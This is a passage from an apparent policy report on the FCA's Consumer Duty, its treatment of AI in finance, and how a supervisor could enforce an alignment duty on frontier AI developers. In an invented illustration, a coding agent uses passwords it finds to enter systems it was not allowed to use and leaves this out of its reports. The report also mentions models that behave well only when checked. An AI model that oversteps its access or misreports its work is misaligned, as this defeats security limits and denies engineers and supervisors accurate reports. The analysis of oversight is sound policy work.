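| Another firm may be breaking the Duty | Tell the FCA | Tell the FCA only about material concerns, after raising them with the other firm where reasonable |
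| Annual board report | A separate report | Part of the board's ordinary reporting |

Firms could also rely on what others in the chain tell them, unless that would be unreasonable. An insurer offering job-loss cover, for example, could accept a lender's assurance that it does not sell the cover to retired people, without auditing the lender's sales. If the insurer's own records then showed hundreds of policyholders over 65, it could no longer rely on that assurance and would have to raise this with the lender.

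One clarification would widen the Duty for some firms. Investments with a minimum of £50,000 are exempt, and some firms had apparently met the minimum by adding several investments together. The FCA wants to make clear that the minimum applies to each investment and each investor.

The FCA's central estimate is that the changes will themselves cost firms a one-off £92.1 million if every firm adjusts its practices. That includes £12.7 million, or about £350 per firm, for reading the new material. Even a high-street credit broker may have to pay this, though hardly any of the material matters to its business. The FCA did not total the savings. At its discount rate of 3.5%, firms would have to save about £11 million a year for ten years to recover £92.1 million. That is around a sixth of the lowest estimate of what they spend on the Duty each year. Savings that large are possible but far from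 certain, because most of the firms have no wholesale business.

### A correction, or a retreat?

The FCA considered issuing more guidance and leaving the rules alone, but firms told it that this would not be enough. They worried about breaching rules written in terms of outcomes and wanted clearer lines. Black expected this of firms that fear misreading a principle, although the FCA had not yet fined anybody under the Duty.

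It gave them some of the lines they asked for. It also considered replacing "material influence" with a simpler test, such as whether a firm makes decisions about the product. It decided against this partly because a simpler one might encourage box-ticking, and partly because firms had already worked out what "material influence" meant for them and would have to pay to repeat that work.

So the Duty is becoming more rule-based mainly in its scope. The proposals define which firms it covers in much more detail than what those firms owe their customers. They would not help an insurer decide whether £20 a month is fair value.

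Some industry lawyers had hoped for more. Travers Smith's *A lot of changes, not a lot of change* (2026) welcomes the exclusion of foreign customers but calls most of the rest minor clarifications. The firm thinks the new "substantive control" test is vague and complicates an arrangement that was already flexible. Freshfields is more positive about the list of exclusions, but notes that borderline firms will still have to use their judgement. The FCA agrees that they will, and says it wants the rules to stay flexible as business models change.

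The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA on behalf of consumers, instead wanted it to be clear which firm in a long chain is accountable when something goes wrong, so that customers know where to seek compensation. The FCA believes its proposals will help, and they might if the written agreements between firms are clear. But a customer won't normally see those agreements, and each firm could say it had reasonably relied on another.

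The pressure for growth certainly influenced the timing, and customers abroad would lose protection. The FCA also describes its approach as "rebalancing risk", which means accepting some additional risk of harm in return for lower costs, provided the harm stays within "tolerable" limits, which it does not quantify. It plans to watch for harm using complaints and other indicators, but these have so far been a poor measure of the Duty's effects.

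However, the FCA refused to exempt wholesale firms as a class, because that would leave distributors responsible for products they had not designed. It also declined to switch off parts of the Duty where other rules overlap, saying that this could weaken protection across the retail investment market and remove a means of enforcement. The proposals look like a sensible correction for firms with no real influence over retail customers. But if the FCA later used the same reasoning about cost and tolerable harm to lower what it expects of firms that sell to the public, it would weaken the Duty.

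### Has the rulebook become shorter?

The FCA also said the Duty would let it remove detailed rules it no longer needed. It asked firms for suggestions in July 2024 and reports its progress in its *Consumer Duty requirements review*. By June 2026 it had simplified some of its rules for insurance and funeral plans, changed how firms report complaints, and deleted leftover references to Treating Customers Fairly. It was still working on the rules for advertising consumer credit, and had decided against broader reviews of its rules on product governance, client assets, and staff training and competence.

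The list of completed work is long, but some of it has little to do with the Duty, such as changes to the regime for senior managers, which the FCA itself labels as wider policy work. Deleting old references to fair treatment tidies the Handbook but doesn't reduce what firms have to do, because the Duty requires more of them than Principle 6 did. CP26/23 would add a Handbook chapter on the Duty's scope, drawn partly from existing provisions, and a new chapter of guidance on distribution chains. The FCA has promised an update on the combined benefits of its streamlining but has not said how many rules the Duty has allowed it to remove.

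The FCA also credits the Duty with helping it resist writing new detailed rules. This could be worth more to firms than the deletions, since firms would have had to pay to comply with each new rule, but nobody can count the rules the FCA would otherwise have written.

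## How has the FCA applied its principles to AI used by financial firms?

The FCA has resisted writing detailed new rules for AI, and says on its website, "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI." It thinks its existing rules already deal with many of the risks, and that a flexible approach focused on outcomes suits a fast-moving technology and supports growth. A bank that uses software to decide who gets a loan therefore owes its customers the same Consumer Duty as a bank whose staff make the decision.

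The FCA's application of its principles to AI is the closest thing to a real test of whether supervisors can specify what a vague duty requires for AI, but it only tests how financial firms use AI. The FCA examines whether a bank's customers get good outcomes, not whether the model's developer trained it to pursue the right aims. It usually has no authority over a technology company that only sells software to banks.

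Besides the Duty, the FCA relies on the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives answerable for particular parts of a firm. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA considers that AI does not reduce this accountability, even when an outside company supplies the system. A head of lending who approves a model must take reasonable steps to make sure it works properly. It is less clear how well she has to understand it, especially if the engineers who built it can't explain a particular decision.

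### A lending model under the Consumer Duty

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide which applicants can borrow £5,000 for a year and at what interest rate. The lender trained the model on loans it made when rents were low, and the model predicts that 4% of renters will fall behind on repayments. The lender makes 200 loans to renters each quarter. These figures are invented.

| When the lender made the loans | Renters who fell behind | Share |
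|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 8 | 4% |
| Second quarter | 14 | 7% |
| Third quarter | 22 | 11% |

The Duty requires the lender to avoid causing foreseeable harm. By the third set of results, the lender can clearly foresee that the model will go on approving renters who can't afford the loans, so it must correct the model or stop using it for renters. The second set is harder to judge. If the true rate were still 4%, 14 or more renters would fall behind in about 3% of quarters, so the lender might just have been unlucky. The Duty sets no threshold for acting, so one prudent lender would investigate at once, while another might wait for the next results, by which time 14 more renters would be in trouble than the model predicted.

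The lender may have been at fault before it made any of these loans. WilmerHale says the FCA treats data quality as a core conduct risk. The FCA expects firms to understand the limits of their training data and to watch for drift, where a model becomes less accurate as the world changes. This lender could have tested the model against higher rents before using it. On that reading, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable test would have revealed it, even if nobody can explain why the model approved a particular renter.

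Fair value concerns the price the model sets. Suppose two borrowers are equally likely to fall behind, and each will repay the whole loan with interest after a year. The model charges one of them 12%, or £600, and the other 19%, or £950, because it has learned that people who apply by phone late at night, as the second borrower did, seldom compare offers. The second borrower gets nothing for the extra £350, and the lender takes no extra risk.

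A difference in price doesn't prove poor value, since £950 might be close to what other lenders charge. But the Duty's monitoring rule means the lender must look into why late-night applicants do worse. It would struggle to defend charging people more because they don't shop around, particularly if many are in financial distress. Linklaters suggests the Duty could also lead firms to tell customers about their use of AI and check that the AI doesn't discriminate against vulnerable people.

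The lender could delete the time of application from the data, but the model might still predict from other details which applicants are unlikely to compare offers, so the lender would have to check the prices again. A duty about outcomes has an advantage here over a list of forbidden data, because a lender could obey the list and still charge the same prices.

If the lender had told the model to maximise profit, an AI researcher might call the model well aligned with the lender because it did what the lender wanted, but the lender could still have breached the Duty. A bank could also comply with the Duty while using a model with dangerous aims, as long as nothing had yet given a prudent bank reason to expect harm to its customers.

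### The Treasury Committee and the Mills Review

The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA's approach in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026. According to Linklaters, the committee thought that "wait-and-see" regulation exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reported that the MPs wanted guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the AI their firms use. They also asked the FCA and the Bank of England to run stress tests of market shocks caused by automated systems. In requesting guidance, the MPs took the existing rules as given and asked the FCA to explain them.

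In the same month, the FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to review how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. Mills invited views from 26 January to 24 February, and the FCA published the review, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), on 6 July.

Mills made seven recommendations. The last five, as the law firm HSF Kramer lists them, are to:

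- monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory frameworks
- expand the FCA's AI Lab, where firms can try out their systems
- put in place the foundations for finance carried out by AI agents
- build an "AI-enabled agentic supervisory model" for the FCA itself
- develop a public-interest AI service to help people manage their money

According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, both regimes the FCA relies on will stay as they are, although the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. The FCA welcomed the review and said relying on the two regimes had been "critical" to keeping pace with change. The FCA was judging its own policy, and it did not compare the results with what detailed rules might have achieved.

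*FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mills found principles a credible foundation. The review's most important criticism was that the FCA's supervision could not remain "firm-by-firm", because many firms will depend on the same AI systems.

Suppose 30 lenders buy the lending model from one supplier. Each tests it and compares its results with those of the other 29, and all of them look prudent. If the model underestimates the risk to renters, all 30 make the same mistake, and a supervisor who visits them one at a time may be reassured that their results agree. The Duty's standard of what a prudent firm would do is much less useful when every firm does the same thing.

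### The October examples

The FCA published the guidance on 19 October 2026, about ten weeks before the committee's deadline. To prepare, it had reopened an online consultation, the AI Input Zone, on 14 May to invite views on what "good" looks like, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). In June the FCA's Alex Smith wrote that the examples needed to be based on current practice and that staff were discussing governance, testing, customer outcomes and explainability with firms, as FOW (2026) reported.

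The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws its examples of good and poor practice from these discussions, supervision and the AI Lab. In the lab's AI Live Testing and Supercharged Sandbox schemes, the FCA can watch firms try out a system before many customers depend on it. Under Treating Customers Fairly, supervisors mostly saw a product after firms had begun selling it. But firms volunteer for the lab's schemes, and those that do may well be more careful than the rest.

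The examples cover three areas, according to a Latham & Watkins briefing in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026): the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep running when something fails. The FCA also warned firms about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). To avoid this, each of the 30 lenders might need another way to assess applications if the supplier's model failed.

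None of this creates a new rule. Addleshaw Goddard says the FCA has committed to producing practice guidance "rather than new rules". Like the FCA's other examples of practice, the examples in this guidance do not bind firms, and a firm that copies one probably can't rely on the protection that formal guidance gives.

In practice, firms will find the examples hard to ignore. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision of AI and advises firms to compare each use with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Also in October, Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported lawyers' warning that the FCA would use supervision and enforcement against failings it had detected at more than 200 firms. That number means little unless we know how serious the failings were and how many firms the FCA examined, since 200 would be most of a sample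 of 250 but under 1% of the firms subject to the Duty.

### AI agents and the need for a licence

On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. AI agents can act for a customer as well as answer questions. The document followed a joint statement on personal AI agents by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators that includes the FCA.

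The FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). It expects firms to identify which of an agent's activities need authorisation and to consider whether their own systems are resilient enough. Some products may need authorisation at launch, while others may need it later as they gain new abilities, for example if an assistant that explains how overdrafts work starts applying for them.

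A company that builds AI agents may need a licence even if it calls itself a technology provider, according to Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*. If an authorised firm uses an agent, the obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser reported in *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

The November expectations are not rules either, but the requirement for authorisation comes from the Financial Services and Markets Act, which makes it an offence to carry on a regulated activity without permission. A developer that ignores the FCA's view of an agent therefore takes a bigger risk than a bank that ignores an example of good practice. Authorisation would also normally bring a developer that serves retail customers under the Consumer Duty. The FCA can apply this duty, its broadest principle, to an AI company only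 if the company's product falls within the Act's much more exact list of activities. After the Mills Review, A&O Shearman expected the FCA to review that boundary within three to six months.

*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that by the end of November the FCA had also given examples of good and poor practice for agents, and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. For instance, a bank might let an agent move up to £200 between a customer's own accounts but make it ask before borrowing. The bank would still have to decide whether £200 was the right limit.

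### How long firms waited

The FCA had known for years that financial firms were interested in AI. Latham & Watkins trace its early work to a 2016 statement on insurers' use of "big data", and BCLP report the results of its third AI survey.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | FCA statement on big data in general insurance |
| October 2019 | First survey of machine learning by the FCA and the Bank of England |
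| October 2022 | Joint discussion paper on AI |
| October 2023 | Summary of the responses |
| 2024 | FCA's *AI Update*, on how its existing rules apply |
| November 2024 | Third survey: 75% of firms use AI and another 10% plan to within three years |
| October 2026 | Examples of good and poor practice |
| November 2026 | Expectations for AI agents |

The October examples came seven years after the first survey and almost two years after the survey that found three-quarters of firms using AI. During those almost two years, firms had the general explanation in the *AI Update*. They were still worse off than under the Consumer Duty itself, because the FCA published detailed guidance on the Duty a year before its rules took effect. The FCA was much quicker with AI agents, setting out its expectations while firms were still moving from experiments to real use.

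Waiting had some advantages. By the 2024 survey, 17% of AI uses involved foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and examples written in 2019 would have been no help with them. But lenders were using statistical models long before chatbots, and guidance on old data or unfair pricing would probably have stayed useful. The FCA could have published that guidance first and added to it later.

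Firms have generally supported using existing rules for AI but have wanted more clarity about how they apply. In *FS2/23*, the Bank of England's 2023 summary of responses, firms and others said that existing governance structures and the senior managers' regime were sufficient to address the risks of AI, though some rules on models needed strengthening or clarifying. In 2025, participants in the AI Sprint, an FCA event, wanted the regulator to explain how existing rules applied, according to Linklaters. Latham & Watkins say firms welcomed the FCA's decision not to write special rules for AI but found the existing ones hard to apply to new situations.

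Firms mostly thought the FCA had enough rules, but they did not always know what those rules required. They also had an interest in saying there were enough, because new rules would cost them money. TheCityUK, an industry body, told the Mills Review that its members wanted clarity on particular uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology companies were involved. Some favoured non-binding examples, while others wanted the FCA to clarify only where there was evidence of a clearly defined problem. The October examples are less than two months old, so it is too early to tell whether they have settled firms' doubts or changed how firms treat customers.

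### The regulator's own AI

The FCA also plans to use AI to supervise firms. On 19 October, its chief data, information and intelligence officer gave a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), at a Bloomberg event. The same day, the FCA said it would become an "agentic regulator", according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. It wants to use AI to automate more of its supervisory work and analyse what firms do, so that it can step in sooner when something looks wrong.

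This could ease one of the main weaknesses of supervising by principle. The FCA has historically supervised only a few dozen firms closely. Its staff have read a small sample of firms' board reports, whereas software could compare every report with the firm's complaints and prices. The thousands of small firms that have had to learn from published examples might then get some individual attention.

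If software flags the lender because renters are falling behind, a supervisor still has to explain what a prudent lender would have done and listen to the reply. Firms may also learn to write reports that pass the software's checks. The FCA could test for this by having supervisors and the software assess the same firms separately and publishing how often they agree, as the researchers did with Australia's nursing-home inspectors. The FCA would also need to know which models its software relies on, because if it used the same model as the 30 lenders, it could overlook the same flaw.

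## How would a supervisor-led alignment duty work, and how does it compare with technical standards?

The FCA supervises firms that use AI, but no country has yet given a supervisor the job of making developers align it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest published case for starting with broad principles. It recommends that legislators begin with requirements as general as making frontier systems "safe and secure", while regulators and independent experts closely monitor how developers comply. Governments would urgently hire people able to judge the results, and regulators would write more detailed rules as good practice emerged.

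The proposal depends on seven assumptions, including that developers know more than regulators about which safety measures work. Schuett and colleagues still propose close supervision. They would give regulators investigative powers, and suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

### How specific should each requirement be?

Schuett and colleagues judge each requirement separately, because a law may need precise wording on one subject and broad wording on another. They decide how specific each requirement can safely be by asking how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what conduct would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far developers' incentives match the public interest.

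The choice of whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the detail depends on who has the expertise and information, who can update the text quickly enough, and whose incentives fit the law's purpose. It also depends on whether the body that delegates the work can oversee the body that does it.

Schuett and colleagues try this method on nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper. One is a capability scaling policy, in which a developer names the dangerous abilities that would require extra safeguards and commits to testing for them and to pausing if it can't put the safeguards in place. They would keep this requirement abstract because experts disagree about which safeguards suit which abilities. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies know too little to write the policy themselves, so regulators should start by overseeing the policies that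 developers write.

For reporting to the government, by contrast, regulators already know roughly what information they need, and many developers already publish descriptions of their models. Developers also have commercial reasons to disclose little. Schuett and colleagues would therefore make reporting requirements quite specific, and they think regulators could write them without a standards body.

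The two examples differ mainly in whether anyone knows enough to write a precise rule. Incentives matter less to the comparison than they seem to. In the reporting example, the conflict between developers' interests and the public's counts in favour of precise rules. But elsewhere Schuett and colleagues accept that the same conflict could favour either approach, since a developer that would abuse a vague duty might also exploit gaps in a precise one.

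The nine practices do not include a duty to align AI systems, though alignment appears as a subject for research. By the same reasoning, such a duty would have to be broad, because nobody has a procedure that reliably aligns a system. The rules about what developers must tell the supervisor could be precise from the start.

### What the supervisor would do

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes supervision as the right to see a company's private information combined with discretion over how to respond. Legislation would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would read internal documents, observe meetings and question staff. At first they might mainly spread good practice from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could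 delay a release, order changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

British financial firms work under a similar arrangement, since they need permission to do business and the FCA can restrict it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also want the law to cover large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. A supervisor of companies can act before there is a product, which matters because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out, some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, often long before its release.

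According to *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind the post, supervision is justified only if no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the dangers of official discretion, and supervision could succeed. Wills thinks frontier AI meets this test, but whether it does depends partly on how well technical standards would achieve the same aim.

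### From duty to decision: an illustration

The duty, developer and figures in this example are invented. Suppose a legislature enacts the following sentence:

> A frontier developer must act to ensure that its AI systems serve the people they work for and stay within the limits that the law, the developer and those people set.

This wording specifies whose aims count, which is part of what the word "aligned" leaves open. The supervisor judges the developer by what a prudent developer would do, as under the Consumer Duty. The duty applies during training and internal use as well as after release, and five outcomes explain what it requires.

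| Outcome | Evidence the developer might supply |
|---|---|
| 1. Systems do what users ask, as the users would understand it | Users' ratings of a random sample of finished tasks |
| 2. Systems use only the access that people have given them | Counts of breaches, in tests and in real use |
| 3. Systems report accurately what they have done | Comparisons of their reports with activity logs |
| 4. People can stop, correct or retrain systems without resistance | Results of unannounced shutdown drills |
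| 5. Systems do not harm outsiders to get a task done | Incident records and complaints from non-users |

The developer's engineers use its coding agent every day. In its quarterly report to the supervisor, the developer says that the agent went beyond its permitted access in 10 of 5,000 test tasks, or 0.2%. The supervisor's staff then sample 2,000 real tasks from the developer's internal logs.

| Length of task | Tasks sampled | Breaches | Share |
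|---|---|---|---|
| Under eight hours | 1,700 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Eight hours or more | 300 | 21 | 7% |
| All | 2,000 | 24 | 1.2% |

In each breach, the agent had found a password in a file and used it to enter a system that nobody had told it to use. The developer had tested only short tasks, so its figure was accurate for those tasks but missed almost all of the problem. The FSA found a similar gap when advisers' files looked better than the advice mystery shoppers had heard.

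The supervisor begins with feedback. The developer replies that the agent had permission to read the files, and that the engineers were happy with most of the results. Outcome 2 doesn't specify whether permission to read a password includes permission to use it, so the two sides consider the limit's purpose. The company uses separate passwords for its systems so that a mistake in one can't spread to the rest. An agent that uses any password it finds defeats that purpose. The developer accepts this, adds long tasks to its tests and retrains the agent. The supervisor publishes an anonymized account of the case so that other developers can check their own tests.

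Three months later, a new sample of 300 long tasks contains 15 breaches, or 5%. The fall from 21 breaches could easily be due to chance, so the supervisor orders an outside review at the developer's expense. The reviewers find that training still rewards the agent for finishing a task and does nothing to discourage it from using stray passwords. In 9 of the 15 cases, the agent also did not mention the password in its report to the engineer. That breaches outcome 3 and is more worrying than the original problem, because engineers rely on these reports to catch mistakes.

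The supervisor now asks the developer to stop using the agent for long tasks, or for any work on training its successor, until the developer has fixed the fault. If the developer refuses, the supervisor can impose the restriction, and the developer can ask a tribunal to overturn it.

A penalty would require some fault by the developer, as it does under the FCA's Principles. Suppose investigators discover that managers saw the breaches in their own logs before the first quarterly report and left them out of it. The supervisor fines the company for this and publishes its reasons. If the managers had looked carefully and still missed the problem, the restriction could stand, but a fine would be hard to justify.

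The supervisor's task is relatively easy in this example because the logs recorded what the agent did. A system that behaved well only when it predicted that it would be checked would be much harder to catch.

### How much of this exists?

Private evaluators already do some of this work, with developers' permission. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions.

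METR's earlier work resembles other parts of financial supervision. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment is the closest thing yet to an FCA multi-firm review. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report and said it expected the company to change the public version. It had asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about particular passages, much as a supervisor might.

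OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's controls, whether models do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a separate six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will check how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models.

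OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do anything.

These evaluators have the access to information that Wills includes in supervision, but not the power to act on it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, quotes the banking law scholar Julie Andersen Hill on this difference. Examiners inside a large American bank can order it to stop a line of business, limit its growth or change its managers, whereas evaluators at an AI company can only investigate and report. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check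 On Anthropic?*, adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that METR's staff are too few and too close socially to the company.

Evaluators that cannot order changes depend heavily on what they can publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. A supervisor could have ordered changes based on that evidence without publishing any of it.

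OpenAI's terms set a different limit, barring Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can still say so. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both developers had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, partly to protect trade secrets.

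Anthropic's evaluation and Britain's skilled person reviews differ little in who pays. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. British firms also pay for skilled person reviews, but the FCA decides that a review is necessary, sets its scope and approves the expert. Hill told CNBC that evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the developer chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their findings.

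Some governments do have powers over developers. Article 93 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. California can seek civil penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. Neither law contains an alignment duty, so a regulator would have to connect a case like the coding agent's to the severe risks the laws cover.

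In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability could give courts considerable influence over what developers must do. The FSA avoided that outcome by barring private claims under its Principles. The proposal is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

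| Step in the illustration | Financial counterpart | Nearest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly figures | Management information and board reports | Developers' own risk reports |
| Sampling of internal logs | Supervisors' visits, mystery shopping | METR staff at Anthropic, four assessors at OpenAI; government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act draft |
| Feedback to one developer | Letters and meetings | METR's review of Anthropic's risk report |
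| Published example | Multi-firm review | METR's assessment of four developers |
| Outside review | Skilled person review | Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic |
| Restriction | Voluntary or own-initiative requirement | The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models |
| Penalty | Fine and public finding | EU fines, California's civil penalties |

### Harmonised standards and the EU's timetable

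The EU chose to specify its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, mainly through technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules, largely because firms would otherwise have had to comply without the standards.

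The amendment that followed has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The first group was originally due to comply in August 2026, 16 months earlier.

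These standards would not cover how to align a frontier model, because the Act deals with general-purpose models separately. The Act was designed around standards, but frontier models needed something quicker, so Article 55 lets developers of the most powerful general-purpose models rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is available. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting developers and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

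| | Supervisor-led duty | Harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The duty can apply at once, but useful guidance may take years | Firms may have to wait for the text, as under the AI Act |
| Certainty | Low at first, higher as guidance and decisions accumulate | High once published, for the cases the text covers |
| Adaptability | The supervisor can change its guidance quickly | A committee has to agree on each revision |
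| Who decides | The supervisor, subject to a tribunal | Committees of experts, subject to the Commission's acceptance |
| Openness to challenge | A developer can appeal, but settlements leave the supervisor's reading untested | A developer can comply another way, but must prove that it has |
| Cost | Expert staff for each developer, and advice on what the duty means | Drafting, revision, testing and paperwork |
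| Cross-border use | Powers are hard to use on staff and records abroad | Several countries can accept the same text and test results |

Supervisors can be slow. Banks waited years for the FCA's examples of good practice for AI, but the Consumer Duty applied to their lending models from 2023 even without those examples, whereas the EU postponed its duties.

Cost is probably a stronger reason to choose supervision for frontier AI than it was for finance. Schuett and colleagues count only a handful of frontier developers, so a supervisor could put a team in each, whereas the FCA can watch only a small fraction of its firms closely. Kaplow's reasoning also supports using principles where few cases arise. However, each developer might make thousands of decisions under the duty, and if many of them were alike, a technical standard would become more attractive.

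Supervision is weakest across borders. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* suggests that one country's law can influence foreign developers, for example through a "London Effect", in which companies find it easier to follow British requirements everywhere. That might work for a published requirement, but a British supervisor would still struggle to sample a Californian company's logs without the company's consent or American help. With a shared standard, the developer could give every government the same test results.

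### The best case for standards

A developer needs to know what it must do before it spends heavily on a training run. If a technical standard specifies the tests, the developer can plan for them. Under a broad duty, the developer may learn how the supervisor interprets that duty only after spending the money.

If a supervisor uses a published test, others can also check the result, because a laboratory with access to the model can repeat the test. If the supervisor declares a model acceptable on evidence that nobody else may see, the public has to trust the supervisor. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

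A written standard also depends less on having good officials. Wills acknowledges that supervisors may defer too much to an industry that pays far better than government, or may use their discretion arbitrarily. The British record gives some reason for concern, since banks kept misselling payment protection insurance while the FSA was questioning them about fairness.

These arguments are good when somebody knows what the rules should say. Schuett and colleagues accept that detailed rules might be better if adequate safety measures existed, people outside the developers could improve them, and legal certainty were a priority. In the illustration, a committee could not have written a test for the misuse of stray passwords until somebody noticed that agents used them.

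When a test is fixed, developers also know exactly what to aim for. Schuett and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An AI developer could produce a similar result without meaning to cheat, if training a system to pass the test taught it to behave well only in test-like conditions.

### Combining the two

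Few people who favour supervision want to do without standards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed both a standard-setting process and requirements to register with regulators and report to them. It is harder to decide how much protection a standard should give a developer that follows it.

Suppose the supervisor finds that short tests at several developers miss breaches that occur in long tasks. A standards body could then require tests to include a specified number of tasks as long as those in real use. A developer that followed the standard would be presumed to have tested properly for outcome 2. The presumption might lapse after two years unless the supervisor renewed it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep the power to decide whether following a standard creates such a presumption.

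The supervisor would also need the power to rebut the presumption. Otherwise, a developer that passed the tests could ignore logs showing breaches in 7% of its long tasks. A legislature could avoid a dispute like the British banks' case over payment protection insurance by stating in the alignment duty that a standard covers only the points it names, and that evidence from real use can override it.

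How much the supervisor should rely on precise rules also depends on the developer. Black cites Robert Baldwin's argument that negotiation works well with firms that know what they should do and want to do it, and that principles make such negotiation easier. Clear-cut rules work better with firms that are ill-informed and unwilling. Frontier developers are well-informed, but their willingness to comply may vary with commercial pressure, so a precise duty to report incidents would be useful even if their relations with the supervisor were good.

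Schuett and colleagues expect regulation of frontier AI to become more detailed over time, as conduct rules for payment protection insurance did. American nuclear regulation began with detailed requirements, but the regulator loosened them from the 1990s because they had failed to prevent major accidents and seemed too burdensome. An AI supervisor might have to both add rules for problems that developers have learned to measure and remove them when a new kind of system makes the measurements useless.

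## Which conditions behind the financial record would be missing for AI alignment?

In 2024, Schuett and colleagues based their case for broad principles on seven assumptions, and accepted that more detailed rules might be better if any of them was wrong. The British record and the events of 2026 now allow a rough test of each assumption.

### The seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and that many safety practices are immature. Both assumptions fit AI better than they fitted retail finance. The FSA knew what misselling looked like, and a lender could stop selling job-loss cover to pensioners by asking customers whether they had a job.

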